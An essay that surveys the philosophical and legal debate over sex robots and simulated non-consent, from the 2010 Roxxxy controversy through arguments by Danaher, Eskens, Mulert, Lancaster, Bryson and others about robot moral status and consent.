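# Is it wrong to abuse a humanlike robot? Consent, moral status and acts without a victim

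## What is the dispute about the abuse of humanlike robots?

The ethics of robot abuse, a topic in applied ethics and the philosophy of law, concerns acts that would gravely wrong a person, such as rape, beating or sustained insult, when someone does them to a humanlike robot. Nobody has good evidence that any machine on sale today feels anything, so the usual explanation of why such acts are wrong, that they hurt and violate someone, seems not to apply. Many people still condemn the acts, and philosophers, lawyers and campaigners disagree about whether that condemnation is justified, and on what grounds.

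Much of the public argument goes back to Roxxxy, a life-size female robot that Douglas Hines, a computer engineer, and his New Jersey company TrueCompanion unveiled in January 2010. Buyers could choose among several programmed personalities, including "Frigid Farrah", which the company described as "reserved and shy". The company told customers that if they touched the robot in a private area, it would probably "not be too appreciative".

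The setting became notorious in July 2017, when Laura Bates, founder of the Everyday Sexism Project, attacked it in the New York Times. She wrote that society should not offer rapists a supposedly safe outlet, just as it should not give murderers lifelike dummies to stab. Timmins (2017), in *New Sex Robots with 'Frigid' Setting Allow Men to Simulate Rape*, reported her criticism and the company's reply to British readers. Norris (2017), in *A rape-able sex robot makes the world more dangerous for women*, argued that such a setting teaches its user that overriding a woman's "no" is sexually fulfilling. The Independent's *Sex robots with 'resistance setting' let men simulate rape* reported that Kate Parker, a barrister whose charity teaches school pupils about consent, called for a ban later that year.

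TrueCompanion rejected the accusation. A representative told Timmins that Roxxxy was "simply not programmed to participate in a rape scenario" and that claims otherwise were "pure conjecture". In a fuller statement that The Independent printed, the company compared the setting to a first date. It said the robot would tell a user who moved too fast that they had only just met, and that the user could learn from this how to be intimate with a partner. Hines also denied having intended a "rape robot", according to Grazia's *New 'Frigid' Setting On Sex Robots Simulate Rape*. The company and its critics largely agreed about what the robot would do when touched, but disagreed about what a user would do next. In its published answers, the company did not say how the robot would behave if he carried on.

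It is also unclear whether the setting ever worked. Timmins, Norris and The Independent all relied on the company's advertising and statements, and none of them described the robot in that mode. Norris took the setting to be new, but John Danaher, a lecturer in law at Galway, had quoted the same advertisement three years earlier and called it a "pretty incomplete description". Newsday reported that at a demonstration in 2010, Roxxxy spoke through an internal loudspeaker when someone touched it and depended on a laptop cabled to its back. It could not turn its head or move its lips. The reporter judged that a child's talking toy could do as much. The outcry was therefore a response to an advertised simulated refusal, meaning behaviour by which a robot imitates a person who does not consent, though the robot itself refuses nothing.

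### What counts as a sex robot

The usual definition comes from Danaher, in *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse*, the 2014 article in which he discussed Roxxxy. A sex robot, on his account, is an artefact for sexual stimulation or release with three properties:

- it has a human form;
- it can move;
- it has some artificial intelligence, meaning some ability to sense signals in its surroundings, process them and respond.

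A sex doll has the human form but is inert. Most sex toys are also inert and copy only part of the body. A companion chatbot can hold a conversation and express reluctance in words, but it has no body to touch. Simulated physical refusal requires both a body that a person can act on and behaviour that resembles an objection to that act.

Danaher thinks his argument against abusing a robot becomes more persuasive the closer the robot comes to a person in looks, movement and intelligence. He suggests that the minimum resemblance needed might be quite low and that Roxxxy may already have reached it. The 2010 demonstration gives some reason to doubt this, since Roxxxy could not turn its own head and so hardly met the requirement of movement.

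Danaher limits his discussion of simulated rape to clear signals of non-consent, such as an unambiguous verbal refusal or forcible resistance, and leaves subtler ones for later work. Frigid Farrah fits this limit awkwardly, because an advertisement that promises a lack of appreciation suggests non-consent, as Danaher says, but does not describe a clear refusal.

### What is on sale in late 2026

Most of the products that makers now sell as sex robots are dolls with added features. An American doll owner in Business Insider's *We Were Promised Sex Robots by 2026. Where Are They?* (2026) still wants a machine that combines a body and a voice. He finds existing robots' faces unnatural and their bodies immobile, "like a big Roomba", the robot vacuum cleaner. He uses a doll and a separate chatbot for conversation.

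The more expensive products combine the two from the neck up. *RealDoll's New AI Sex Robots Have Memory and Boundaries* (Fullerton, 2026) described a forthcoming American generation as essentially dolls with robotic heads, which blink, turn and move their lips when they speak. Twelve owners were testing them in October 2026, and the maker expected a price between $21,000 and $24,000. Some of these machines will also give spoken lessons about consent. Chinese factories sell cheaper models. According to *AI 陪伴机器人走向实体化*, the Chinese technology site IT之家's summary of a Bloomberg report from December 2026, basic models there often have a voice module whose conversation is rather stiff, while better ones have moving lips and animated expressions. One manufacturer fits motion and temperature sensors, and says its software adapts to the user's movements over time.

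No sex robot yet has a whole body that moves. One Chinese start-up has announced such a machine for 2027. Fullerton, in *Somnia Lab Sex Robot Model L* (2026), noted that it will not walk, that the company was not yet taking orders and that most of the pictures looked like computer renderings. The earlier case of Roxxxy is another reason to doubt the announcement until the machine is shown to work.

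The market figures also need care because they cover sex dolls as a whole. IBTimes UK's *Bluetooth Vaginas, AI Personalities and Custom Faces* (2026) reported that the research firm Grand View Research valued the global market at $6.6 billion in 2025 and projects $13.4 billion by 2033. According to IT之家's account of the same research, dolls and robots with artificial intelligence make up about a quarter of the market, which comes to roughly $1.65 billion. Few of these products can move more than a head, so sales of sex robots in Danaher's sense must be far smaller.

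An older estimate for sex robots alone, from a website that reviews sex toys, valued the industry at about $200 million, with sales of 56,000 units a year at an average price of $3,567. *A expectativa sobre os robôs sexuais foi superestimada*, an article in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, repeated the estimate along with the site's finding that 17.4% of respondents had had sex with a robot or owned one. Worldwide sales of 56,000 a year are too low to explain that share, so either the sample was very unusual or the respondents were counting dolls and toys. The same article reports that Kate Devlin, who studies sex robots at King's College London, once expected large sales but has since concluded that the market will never be big.

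More people are curious about sex robots than own one. Danaher cites polls from 2013 and 2014 in which about 10% of Americans and 17% of Britons said they would be willing to have sex with a robot. Most of the ethical literature is therefore about a machine that many people can imagine using but very few have encountered.

### Moral status, sentience and consent

Three concepts are central to the dispute. The first is moral status. Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, and so can be the victim of a wrong. A man who kicks his neighbour's bicycle wrongs the neighbour, but not the bicycle, which matters only because somebody owns it and wants to ride it. If he kicks the neighbour's dog, he also wrongs the neighbour, but most people would say he wrongs the dog as well.

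Sentience is the capacity to have experiences, especially pleasure and pain. When a room fills with smoke, a person in it coughs, which is unpleasant for her. A smoke alarm also responds to the smoke, by making a noise, but nobody supposes that it feels anything unpleasant. On the ordinary view, a robot that cries out when a pressure sensor passes some threshold is like the alarm, however much its cry resembles a person's. Philosophers widely accept that a sentient being has moral status, but they disagree about whether something without sentience could have it too.

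Consent is permission that makes an otherwise wrongful act permissible, as when a patient agrees to surgery that would otherwise be assault. Valid consent meets three conditions. It must be informed, so a patient has not validly consented to an operation if the surgeon hid its main risk. It must be voluntary, so an employee who lends his boss a car under threat of dismissal has not validly consented. And it must come from someone able to understand and weigh the act, so a guest who nods but is too drunk to follow what another person is proposing has not consented.

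A being can have moral status without being able to consent. Newborn babies and dogs cannot give valid consent to anything, yet both can be victims, so a robot's inability to consent does not settle whether it has moral status. Danaher assumes, without arguing from consent, that the robots under discussion lack moral status, though he allows that future ones might have it. He makes this assumption because the case for legal protection would be much more straightforward if a robot could be a victim.

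Sometimes the consent at issue is the human user's, not the robot's. Draft Chinese standards from December 2026 would protect users by barring humanoid robots from starting intimate physical contact without the user's clear and explicit consent. Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* (2026) described the standards while they were still open for consultation.

### Four questions and two arguments

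People who argue about these acts are often answering different questions. There are at least four:

1. Does the act wrong the robot?
2. Does it wrong anyone else?
3. Is it bad in some other way?
4. Should the law forbid it?

The reactions of 2017 show how easily concern for the robot can be confused with concern for people. Alan Winfield, a professor at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory whom Norris quoted, said that "a robot cannot give consent", which sounds like a complaint on the robot's behalf, but the victims he had in mind were real women and girls, whose objectification he went on to discuss. Parker also based her case for a ban on harm to people. She said that the robots normalise sexual violence, and that the law already restricts some pornography because of its effects on those who see it. Her argument needs a claim about extrinsic effects, meaning what an act with a robot later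 leads people to do to, or suffer from, other people. Experts were divided on that claim. Noel Sharkey, co-director of the Foundation for Responsible Robotics, told reporters that some people thought it better for rapists to use robots than to attack people, while others thought the robots would encourage them.

Bates's comparison with the stabbing of dummies is harder to classify. It could be a prediction that practice on dummies makes murder more likely, or a judgement that the stabbing is wrong even if no murder ever follows. Philosophers have long disputed whether there are such "harmless wrongs", acts that are wrong although they make no one worse off. One possible explanation is that the stabbing is an expressive wrong, meaning that it is bad because of the attitude it conveys, whatever it causes. Similarly, someone who spits on a photograph of a dead friend injures nobody, but many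 people would still think badly of him for it.

Answering one of these questions leaves much of the rest open. If the robot has no moral status, abusing it cannot wrong the robot, but a user might still owe it to other people not to treat a humanlike thing cruelly. Philosophers call this an indirect duty. Even if the abuse is wrong, the law should not necessarily forbid it, since breaking a promise to a friend is wrong but usually legal. To separate these issues, Danaher focuses on "purely robotic acts", which he stipulates neither encourage nor discourage similar acts against human beings. Setting aside both these extrinsic effects and the robot's moral status, he can ask whether anything about the acts is still wrong and whether the criminal law may address it.

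Both sides of the dispute appeal to consent. The consent objection is that sex with a robot is wrong because the robot cannot consent. The no-consent-needed reply is that a robot is not the kind of thing whose consent is needed, so the act wrongs nobody. Danaher mentions both ideas briefly. He writes that all sex with a robot seems "trivially non-consensual", unless it is a category mistake to apply the word to an artefact. He then sets the question aside and turns to robots that imitate refusal.

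## Does a robot's inability to consent make sex with it wrong?

Danaher passed over the thought that all sex with a robot is non-consensual, but some opponents of sex robots rely on it. According to *Touching at a Distance*, an article about consent and the technology of touch, David Levy, whose book on love and sex with robots argued in their favour, attributes it to critics such as Kathleen Richardson. She founded the Campaign Against Sex Robots in 2015, and on Levy's account she holds that a robot, being an object, could never consent to sex. Written out in steps, the consent objection runs:

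1. Sex is permissible only if every party to it gives valid consent.
2. Only a party that can understand and weigh the act can give valid consent.
3. A sex robot cannot understand or weigh anything.
4. So a sex robot cannot give valid consent.
5. So sex with a sex robot is not permissible.

Many people will find the conclusion absurd, but it is not obvious which premise they should reject. If "a child" replaces "a sex robot", the argument's conclusion is correct, apparently for the right reason. A child who says yes has not validly consented, because she does not understand what she is agreeing to. By the same reasoning, sex with animals and with unconscious people is wrong. Anyone who wants to exempt robots from the argument has to do so without also exempting children, animals and unconscious people.

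In her essay *Is Sex With Robots Rape?*, which won the graduate category of an Oxford practical ethics prize in 2017, Eskens shares the common intuition that sex with a robot need not be wrong for lack of consent. To justify it, she looks for a difference between robots and others who cannot consent.

### What separates a robot from a child?

Programming a robot to consent would not make its consent valid. Eskens points out that consent involves more than its expression. A person has to express it, in words or by conduct, so that others can recognise it, but the expression counts only if she also meets the conditions for valid consent. A manufacturer can supply only the words or the conduct. Programmed consent is therefore "devoid of any normative force", in Eskens's words, just as a contract to sell the family house is void if a seven-year-old signs it.

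A robot's programmed refusal is as invalid as its programmed consent, so the consent objection applies equally to sex with a robot that says yes and sex with a robot that says no. In 2017, critics singled out Frigid Farrah, the setting that seemed to promise a refusal. If they were right to think it worse than the other settings, the reason cannot be that the robot did not consent.

Eskens rejects the view that only human beings' consent matters, because it would permit sex with animals. A wider view, on which consent matters for organic beings but not artificial ones, would rule that out, but she thinks it has an absurd result: the more artificial parts a woman had in her body, the less her consent would count. A defender could reply that consent stops mattering only when a being is entirely artificial, so a woman with a steel hip would be unaffected. This avoids the absurd result but gives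 no reason why the material should matter at all. If surgeons could replace every part of a woman's body while she went on thinking and feeling as before, nobody would conclude that her consent no longer mattered. Being alive is no better as a dividing line, because people do not need consent from every living thing, such as the grass they mow.

A more promising difference between a child and a robot is that sex without consent harms the child but cannot harm the robot. Eskens uses a comparative notion of harm, on which an act harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. A robot has no experiences, so nothing can go better or worse for it. Eskens replies that a harmless act can still be wrong, and she supports this with the case of an adult who sexually abuses an unconscious child. The child feels nothing, never learns of the abuse and suffers no later effects.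 Nobody else knows, and no evidence remains. Eskens adds that the adult regards the act as loving, to rule out the reply that the harm lies in his treating the child as a mere means to gratification. She concludes that the child is no worse off but that the act is still seriously wrong.

The detail about love is the weakest part of the case, since an adult can use a child as a mere means while sincerely calling it love. But Eskens's conclusion doesn't depend on it. If he does use her as a mere means, he wrongs her whether or not her life goes any worse. A better objection comes from philosophers who think a life can go worse in ways its owner never notices. They would say, for instance, that a man is worse off if all his friends secretly despise him, even if he never suspects it. On that view the abuse does harm the child, and harm might still distinguish her from a robot. But it would do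 so only because she has a life that can go well or badly, which is already close to the solution Eskens eventually adopts.

The case shows that an adult can wrong a child without harming her. This does not establish that an act can be wrong when there is nobody to wrong, because the adult wrongs the child.

The remaining proposal is that robots are much further from being able to consent than any child or animal. Eskens replies that mental capacities come in degrees, but valid consent is either given or not. She imagines two people with cognitive disabilities so severe that neither can consent to sex, though one has more developed capacities and so is closer to the threshold for consent. (The printed essay calls this person the more heavily disabled of the two, evidently by mistake.) If being further below the threshold made sex without consent more acceptable, abusing the less capable person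 would be less wrong than abusing the more capable one. Eskens finds this implausible, and she is surely right.

Still, both people in her example have some of the relevant capacities, while a robot has none. One could hold that any such capacity, however slight, brings the full protection of the rule. Eskens considers the point that robots have never had these capacities and never will. She replies that this absence matters only if it is a sign of something else.

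### Moral status and what it leaves out

Eskens argues that whether we need a being's consent depends on its moral status. On the accounts she draws on, sentience is enough to give a being moral status. Some philosophers add sapience as a further ground, meaning a mental life connected over time by capacities such as self-awareness and concern for the future. A sex robot has neither, so Eskens concludes that it does not matter for its own sake and nobody needs its consent. Children, animals and unconscious people do matter for their own sake, so having sex with them requires their consent. Because they cannot give it, others must refrain. Eskens accepts that her conclusion about robots would change if they came to feel anything.

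Moral status alone does not create a need for consent. Eskens describes beings with moral status as ones whose consent we need "in order to do things to them", but this is too broad. A vet vaccinates a dog that is struggling to get off the table, parents change a baby who is screaming in protest, and surgeons operate on an unconscious man after a car crash. The dog, the baby and the man all have moral status and none of them consents, yet these acts are permissible, and it would often be wrong not to do them.

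So the rule has to distinguish between kinds of act. One possible test is whether the act benefits the animal, since vaccination benefits a dog, whereas sex with an animal serves only the human. That test would also rule out riding horses and shearing sheep for human purposes, though few people who do these things think they need the animal's permission. Someone who opposes all such uses of animals could accept that result, but the consent objection would then rest on a much more controversial view of animals than it first seemed to.

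Another candidate is authority over one's own body. On this view, each person has a claim that others not touch her, and by consenting she gives up that claim for a particular act. This fits adults well, including sleeping ones, but fits animals badly. In a shorter version of the essay, Eskens wrote that robots seem to have no claim of authority over their bodies. She also wrote that some animals and some severely impaired people have none, yet painless sexual acts with them are still seriously wrong. Her point about impaired people is doubtful, since a person can have a claim even if somebody else must defend it for her. If she is right about animals, though, sex with them may be wrong because the human being exploits a creature in his power, rather than because consent is missing.

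A more plausible repair is to say that sex with a being that has moral status is permissible only with that being's own valid consent. A parent can agree to a child's operation, and an owner can agree to a dog's vaccination, but neither can authorise sex with the child or the dog. This rule allows the vet to do her work and still rules out sex with a child, an animal or an unconscious person. It doesn't explain why someone else can authorise surgery or vaccination but not sex, and a complete theory would have to.

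However the rule is revised, it does not apply to the robot. Benefits to a being, its authority over its body and its permission matter only if the being matters for its own sake. Moral status is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a consent requirement. To answer the consent objection, Eskens needs only the claim that it is necessary.

Dead bodies are a harder case for her. A corpse has no sentience or sapience, so on her account nobody needs its consent, but most people think using it sexually is seriously wrong. The natural explanation is that the act wrongs the dead person, whose wishes about their body still count, or their family. If so, a person's refusal can protect an object that has no moral status of its own.

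### Two meanings of "non-consensual"

Danaher says that all sex with a robot is "trivially non-consensual". This follows from his starting definition of rape as penetrative sex without consent or a reasonable belief in consent, for which he cites the English Sexual Offences Act 2003. A reader who commented on Eskens's shorter essay quoted the Act's definition of the offence, which requires penetration of "another person". Danaher's paraphrase omits that requirement, so sex with a robot seems to meet his definition.

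Mulert (2026), in *Contextual negation by moral opposition*, objects that Eskens treats the absence of consent from anything as non-consent. She would restrict the term to cases where the act morally requires the entity's consent. She compares a child with a sock, neither of which can consent to sex. A child's inability to consent makes any sexual contact with them non-consensual and abusive, but it would be strange to call the sexual use of a sock non-consensual. In Mulert's view, a robot is like the sock. It may imitate consent or refusal, but it does not give or withhold consent. Another of Eskens's readers made the same point by asking whether people need their refrigerators' consent before they open the door.

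The consent objection goes wrong by using "non-consensual" in two senses. In the broad sense, an act is non-consensual if someone or something involved in it has not consented. Sex with a robot is non-consensual in that sense, but so is putting on a sock, and nobody thinks that wrong. In Mulert's narrow sense, non-consensual sex is always wrong, but nobody can call sex with a robot non-consensual without first showing that it needs the robot's consent. The objection seems to work because it relies on the broad sense to classify sex with a robot as non-consensual and on the narrow sense to condemn it. The word "party" hides this shift. The claim that every party must consent is false if a party is anything involved in the act, and if a party is only someone whose consent the act needs, it still has to be shown that a robot is one.

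Mulert's definition does not settle whose consent an act needs. She says children are humans, "beings whose consent matters morally", and socks are inanimate objects. Animals are neither human nor inanimate, so she must explain separately why sex with them is wrong. Their moral status is part of the explanation. Mulert assumes that the robots she discusses are not conscious and have no moral status on any other ground.

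Mulert also defines imitated non-consent more broadly than Danaher, who kept to unambiguous refusals and forcible resistance. She thinks a definition based on resistance repeats a familiar mistake about rape, the assumption that a woman consents unless she says no or fights. Many victims are reluctant, asleep or drunk and do neither. Mulert therefore includes every sex robot that is technically able to imitate clear agreement but is designed not to, whether it imitates incapacity, reluctance or resistance. Frigid Farrah would count if it worked as advertised.

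One can also describe the acts without deciding whether the robot's consent is missing. Sparrow (2017), in *Robots, rape and representation*, puts "rape" in inverted commas and identifies the acts as ones that would be rape if done to a real person. This description leaves open what, if anything, is wrong with them.

### From "wrongs no one" to "is not wrong"

The no-consent-needed reply can now take a more careful form:

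1. The absence of consent wrongs someone only if the act needed that individual's consent.
2. An act needs consent only from beings with moral status.
3. A sex robot has no moral status.
4. So the absence of the robot's consent does not wrong the robot.
5. Nobody else's consent is missing.
6. So, as far as consent is concerned, the act wrongs no one.

People who give this reply often conclude that the act is not wrong. That conclusion also requires that the act does not wrong anyone in a way unrelated to consent, and that every wrong act has a victim. Suppose a man burns a manuscript he owns. He needs nobody's permission, but he may still wrong his neighbours with the smoke. If the manuscript was the only copy of a great poem, some people would condemn the act even though nobody ever missed the poem.

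The philosophers who think a robot's consent is unnecessary do not claim that this makes all sex with robots permissible. Eskens notes that it might harm women, and that some uses might be wrong because of what they represent or what they reveal about the user's character. She leaves open when, "if at all", sex with a robot would be permissible. Danaher argues that simulated rape is wrong even if the robot is not a victim. Mulert denies that sex with a robot is non-consensual, but holds that simulating rape with one is always impermissible because it expresses disrespect for real people.

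Ordinary sex with a robot also faces objections of this kind. Carlotta Rigotti, a legal scholar at Leiden who published an article on sex robots and consent in 2025, is concerned that machines designed mainly for heterosexual men may reinforce the subordination of women (Universiteit Leiden, *New publication*, 2025). Her concern would remain even if the robot's consent were shown to be unnecessary.

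### Toy or partner?

The bioethicist Nancy Jecker uses a version of the no-consent-needed reply to defend sex robots for older people with disabilities. She writes in *Pride or shame?* (2020) that for some of them the alternative to a robot "is not human intimacy, but celibacy". In *Nothing to be ashamed of* (2021), she connects sexual capacities with central human capabilities, the things people need to be able to do and be to live with dignity. These include bonding with others, expressing emotion and having a meaningful life story. Answering her critics in *Sex robots for older adults with disabilities*, she says that societies ought to take reasonable steps to make the robots available to this group.

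*Robots and sexual ethics*, Earp and Grunt-Mejer's introduction to Jecker's article and the commentaries on it, describes an objection that Jecker anticipates. The objection is that because the robot cannot validly consent, someone who repeatedly has sex with it is repeatedly simulating rape, which will damage his character. Jecker answers that the robot has no thoughts, feelings or wishes and is a mere instrument or toy. Earp and Grunt-Mejer doubt that she can say this and also recommend the robot for the relationship it offers. The robot can do more for the user's capacity to bond with others if their bond resembles one with a human being, but that resemblance also makes it less convincing to call the robot just a toy.

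This is a real difficulty for Jecker, but it does not bring back the consent objection. A child may love a teddy bear more than she loves some of her relatives, but nobody can wrong the bear. Similarly, a user's feelings for a robot do not give it moral status, however close he feels to it, though they might affect his character. A man who regards the robot as a toy is hardly practising how to treat a person, but one who experiences it as a partner, and enjoys the fact that it can never refuse, may be getting used to something bad. The robot's lack of sentience does not remove that worry.

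The objection Jecker faces is overstated, however. If a robot imitates a willing partner, its user is simulating consensual sex. Calling this simulated rape merely because no machine can really consent relies on the broad sense of "non-consensual" that also applies to the sock. A stronger objection would be that the user gets used to a partner whose willingness he never has to consider.

Tom Sorell, whom Earp and Grunt-Mejer quote, makes a similar objection to the relationship itself. He argues that a human being who was always receptive, "no questions asked", would have handed over their sexual will. In sex with a robot, only one person decides what happens, but affiliation, he says, "requires two". Sparrow, in *Sex robot fantasies* (2021), agrees with Jecker that older people need feel no shame about wanting sex but thinks she exaggerates what robots will offer for the foreseeable future.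 The products of late 2026 support his view so far. Alexander Boni-Saenz was more open to the idea. He doubted that many people would find a robot adequate but allowed that some might accept one in old age as a replacement for human intimacy, even if they would have preferred something else. Jecker maintains that robots, unlike other assistive technologies, invite relationships. Earp and Grunt-Mejer knew of no research on what older people themselves think of sex robots and called for some.

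Andria Bianchi considered people whose own ability to consent is in doubt. Someone with dementia may want sex but be unable to give valid consent to a partner, so a strict consent rule can prevent her from having sex. Bianchi suggests that a robot might meet these people's sexual needs "regardless of whether they can provide or understand consent". That is plausible if consent is permission that one individual gives to another. Nobody has to consent to her own acts, and if the robot is only an object, a woman who uses one is acting alone. However, a carer who decides to put her together with the robot is doing something to her and has to justify it.

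### When the robot copies a real person

When a sex robot's makers copy the looks of a particular person, that person's consent is missing. The philosopher Karen Lancaster (2021), who discusses such robots, agrees that the robot is an object and that nobody can wrong it. Her concern is for the person it represents.

Lancaster compares two men. Roy asks an acquaintance, Katie, whether he may create a sex robot in her likeness, and she agrees. Fred asks Jane the same question and she refuses, but he creates the robot anyway. Both men then have sex with the robots. Neither robot can consent, yet Lancaster judges that Fred does something wrong in itself, whatever the consequences, and that Roy does not.

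Lancaster's reasons come from Kant's rule against treating a person merely as a means, and from later work on objectification, which means treating a person as a thing. Martha Nussbaum listed seven features of objectification, including treating someone as a tool, as property or as a being whose feelings do not count. Rae Langton added three more, including treating someone as if she could not speak. Lancaster finds about half of the ten features even in Roy's case, because any such copy reduces a woman to her body and appearance. But she agrees with Nussbaum that objectification is not always wrong, and Roy respected Katie's wishes by asking her. Fred ignores Jane's decision and acts as if she had never spoken. Lancaster finds nine of the ten features in his case, and she thinks his act is wrong because he goes ahead without Jane's consent.

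Lancaster argues that Fred can wrong Jane even if he never touches her and she never finds out. She uses a case much like Eskens's, in which a man rapes a drugged woman who suffers no injury and remembers nothing. He still wrongs her, because she did not consent. Unlike that man, Fred does not act on anyone's body, so Lancaster also has to show that copying someone's looks can require her consent. She accepts that portrait painters, who also use people's appearance, ordinarily do nothing wrong, but replies that consent matters more where sex is concerned. Photographing a woman without her consent is clearly worse if she is having sex than if she is having lunch. Lancaster adds that a robot comes closer to sex with the real person than any picture does, because its user can touch it and it responds.

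The comparison with photographs is persuasive, but it leaves the limits of the consent requirement unclear. Few people think that a man needs a woman's permission to have sexual fantasies about her. Other people might see a robot, unlike a fantasy, but Lancaster deliberately leaves such possible consequences out of her argument. She would need to explain why making a physical copy wrongs Jane even if it never leaves Fred's house.

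According to Lancaster, a robot represents a real person only if its maker intended the likeness. For example, Alan might design a robot as his imaginary ideal woman and, by pure chance, make it look exactly like Cara, whom he has never seen. Bob might make an identical robot by copying Cara on purpose. Only Bob's robot would represent her. Lancaster borrows a comparison from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who argued that an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill has not drawn Churchill. Bob would therefore need Cara's consent, but Alan would not. If Cara came across both robots, she might well find them equally upsetting, but on Lancaster's account only Bob would have wronged her.

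Some robots have already been made to look like real people. Lancaster cites a man who built a robot in 2016 to represent a well-known actress, who could take no legal action against him. She also cites press reports of widowers who bought robots that looked like their dead wives, who could no longer consent or refuse. Most sex robots, however, are not made to look like anyone in particular. For these, Lancaster names no individual whose consent is missing, and she takes no position on whether making them wrongs women as a group.

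## What would make a robot's consent matter?

When a sex robot is not modelled on a real person's appearance, the only consent that could be missing is the robot's own. Eskens thinks this consent is unnecessary while robots have neither sentience nor sapience, but she accepts that this would change if they came to feel anything. People would then have to work out which robots could feel, and they might be tempted to use consent itself as the test.

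### Is consent evidence of moral status?

People can use consent as evidence for or against a robot's moral status. When a robot says it does not want to be touched and pushes a hand away, one onlooker may feel that somebody in there must be objecting. Another may reason that the robot only follows its program, so it can never really agree or refuse and is therefore a mere thing.

Neither inference works. The first onlooker's fails because a machine can produce the word "yes" or "no" without being owed anything, as a voice recorder does at the press of a button. More complicated machinery does not change this by itself. A lift that announces it is overloaded and stays where it is does not object to its passengers. The second onlooker's inference fails because people can wrong newborn babies, who cannot consent.

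One could object that these machines are too simple to prove much, because no decision lies behind their words. Suppose instead that a robot could meet the requirements of valid consent by understanding a proposal, weighing it against other things it wants and answering without pressure. On many accounts such a robot would have moral status, but the evidence would be its ability to understand and weigh the proposal. Once we had established that ability, we would learn nothing more about its status from hearing it say yes. The answer alone would be very weak evidence, since a programmer can make a robot say the same words without understanding them. Spoken refusals are even weaker evidence when they come from language models. These models learn from vast amounts of human writing, which is full of people objecting and pleading, so they can produce a convincing refusal whether or not they feel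 anything.

Moral status therefore has to be settled before consent, though only in part. To decide whether a robot's refusal binds them, people need to know whether the robot matters for its own sake and whether it has a will that the act would go against. They don't need a complete theory of moral status. A robot could meet the first condition without meeting the second. For example, a machine might feel heat and cold, sometimes unpleasantly, and feel nothing else. It would be wrong to freeze it for fun. But if its maker also programmed it to say "no" when touched, the word would have no connection with anything it felt, and ignoring the word would not wrong the machine.

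### What a refusal means on different accounts

*The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (Harris and Anthis, 2021) reviewed 294 academic works and found widespread agreement that some artificial entities could deserve moral consideration in the future, if they do not already. Authors disagreed about the grounds. Sentience or consciousness seemed to be the most common, but some authors proposed autonomy, rationality, self-control or moral reasoning. These accounts have different implications for a robot that turns away from its user and says "no, I don't want to".

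If sentience is what counts, the refusal matters only when some experience lies behind it. A robot that felt distress at being touched would have grounds for complaint even if it had no idea what sex was, just as a struggling dog does. What it said would hardly matter. A maker could build a robot that felt the distress but always said yes, and its user would have no warning that he was hurting it.

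Accounts based on higher cognitive capacities give more weight to the robot's reasons. Its refusal counts if it understands that it has a future and refuses because of what it plans or values. In principle, a robot without any feelings could qualify. That is plausible only if a plan can matter when nothing ever feels good or bad to the planner. A chess program has the aim of keeping its queen, but an opponent who takes the queen does not wrong the program. A defender of these accounts would say that the program does not understand itself or why it should want anything. That is true, but it does not show that such understanding would be enough without feeling. These accounts would also exclude newborn babies if they made such capacities the sole basis of moral status.

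In 2014, Danaher assumed that the robots he was discussing lacked moral status, but he has since proposed a test for it that relies only on behavior. Under this "ethical behaviorism," which Harris and Anthis list among the newer frameworks, a robot that consistently behaves much like a being with moral status should receive the same treatment. Saying "no" at the right moment would not be enough, since the robot would have to behave like a person or an animal across a wide range of situations. People who think a robot could imitate pain perfectly without feeling it will reject the test.

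The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel object to basing how we treat a thing on what it is like inside. On their relational view, moral consideration depends on how an entity "is treated in actual social situations and circumstances" (Gunkel, quoted in Harris and Anthis). Suppose a household greets its robot in the morning, apologises for bumping into it and stops when it says no. The robot's refusal may carry moral force in that household, even if an identical robot in a warehouse has no claim on anybody.

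The relational view reflects how people usually live with one another. Parents do not look for proof that their baby is conscious before they comfort her. But taken literally, the view gives the least protection to the robots that might need it most. If an owner ignored every refusal from the first day, his robot would have little standing, and he could cite his own conduct as the reason. Human slavery is a more serious problem for the view. Slaveholding societies treated people as property, but those people mattered just as much as their owners. A relationist can say that those societies related to them wrongly, but needs some standard besides existing practice to explain why.

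Jecker, Atiure and Ajei, in *Two Steps Forward*, defend a relational account that applies African ideas of personhood to "pro-social" robots. They give human beings priority over such robots and answer an objection to doing so. Elsewhere, Jecker calls a sex robot a mere instrument or toy. That description is harder to defend on a relational account if the robot's owner has lived with it for ten years and treats it as a partner. In the thesis *On Empathy and Alterity*, Fox (2018) asks whether sex robots can be abused, and likewise uses the case to consider less Western and less human-centred accounts of moral status.

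### Bryson's case for treating robots as tools

In *Robots should be slaves*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2010) argues that people should stop describing robots as persons. People own robots completely, she says, and determine their goals and behaviour, either directly or by deciding how the robots acquire their intelligence. She thinks companies should make and sell robots as slaves, and the law should class them as slaves rather than as companions of equal standing. In her view, humanising robots dehumanises real people further and leads to bad decisions about resources and responsibility. A man might spend money on his robot's supposed happiness when his mother needs it for her care, or a manufacturer might blame a robot for an injury that the company's engineers could have prevented.

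On this view, a robot that seems to refuse sex is a misleading product, because it gives the impression that somebody is there to refuse.

Bryson's use of the word "slave" has drawn attention away from her argument. Kathleen Richardson's *Sex Robot Matters* (Technology and Society, 2017) defines slavery as the coercive and controlled use of another human being, and stresses that it still exists. By this definition nobody can enslave a machine, and "tool" would have served Bryson better. In *Designing Virtuous Sex Robots* (2019), however, Peeters and Haselager think that seeing a humanoid robot capable of emotional and sexual interaction as a tool "is like being in a relationship with a slave". They accept that present robots are not sentient, so they are concerned about what such a relationship does to the human in it. Bryson could answer that this is a good reason not to sell tools that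 look and talk like partners.

Her advice about what to build does not show that a robot could never have moral status. If a company ignored her and built a sentient robot, its customers' property rights would not cancel the robot's moral claims, just as buying a dog does not entitle the buyer to torment it.

### Frank and Nyholm on robots that consent

Frank and Nyholm (2017), in *Robot sex and consent*, start from a 2017 European Parliament resolution suggesting that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might eventually have the status of "electronic persons". They argue that if sex robots joined the legal community on those terms, the question of sexual consent would arise, because sex between human persons is legally and morally permissible only with consent. They ask whether a consenting robot is conceivable, possible and desirable, and consider reasons for answering yes and no to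 each question.

Whether we can conceive of a robot consenting depends on what consent is. If consent is a public act with conventional effects, like signing a form, we can easily picture a robot doing it. If it is a state of mind, such as deciding to let something happen, the robot would first need a mind. Frank and Nyholm also discuss critics who doubt that consent is an adequate standard for sexual ethics. A person can agree to sex she does not want, perhaps from a sense of duty, and her partner may treat her badly even with her permission. So even a robot that could consent might have grounds for complaint about sex it had agreed to.

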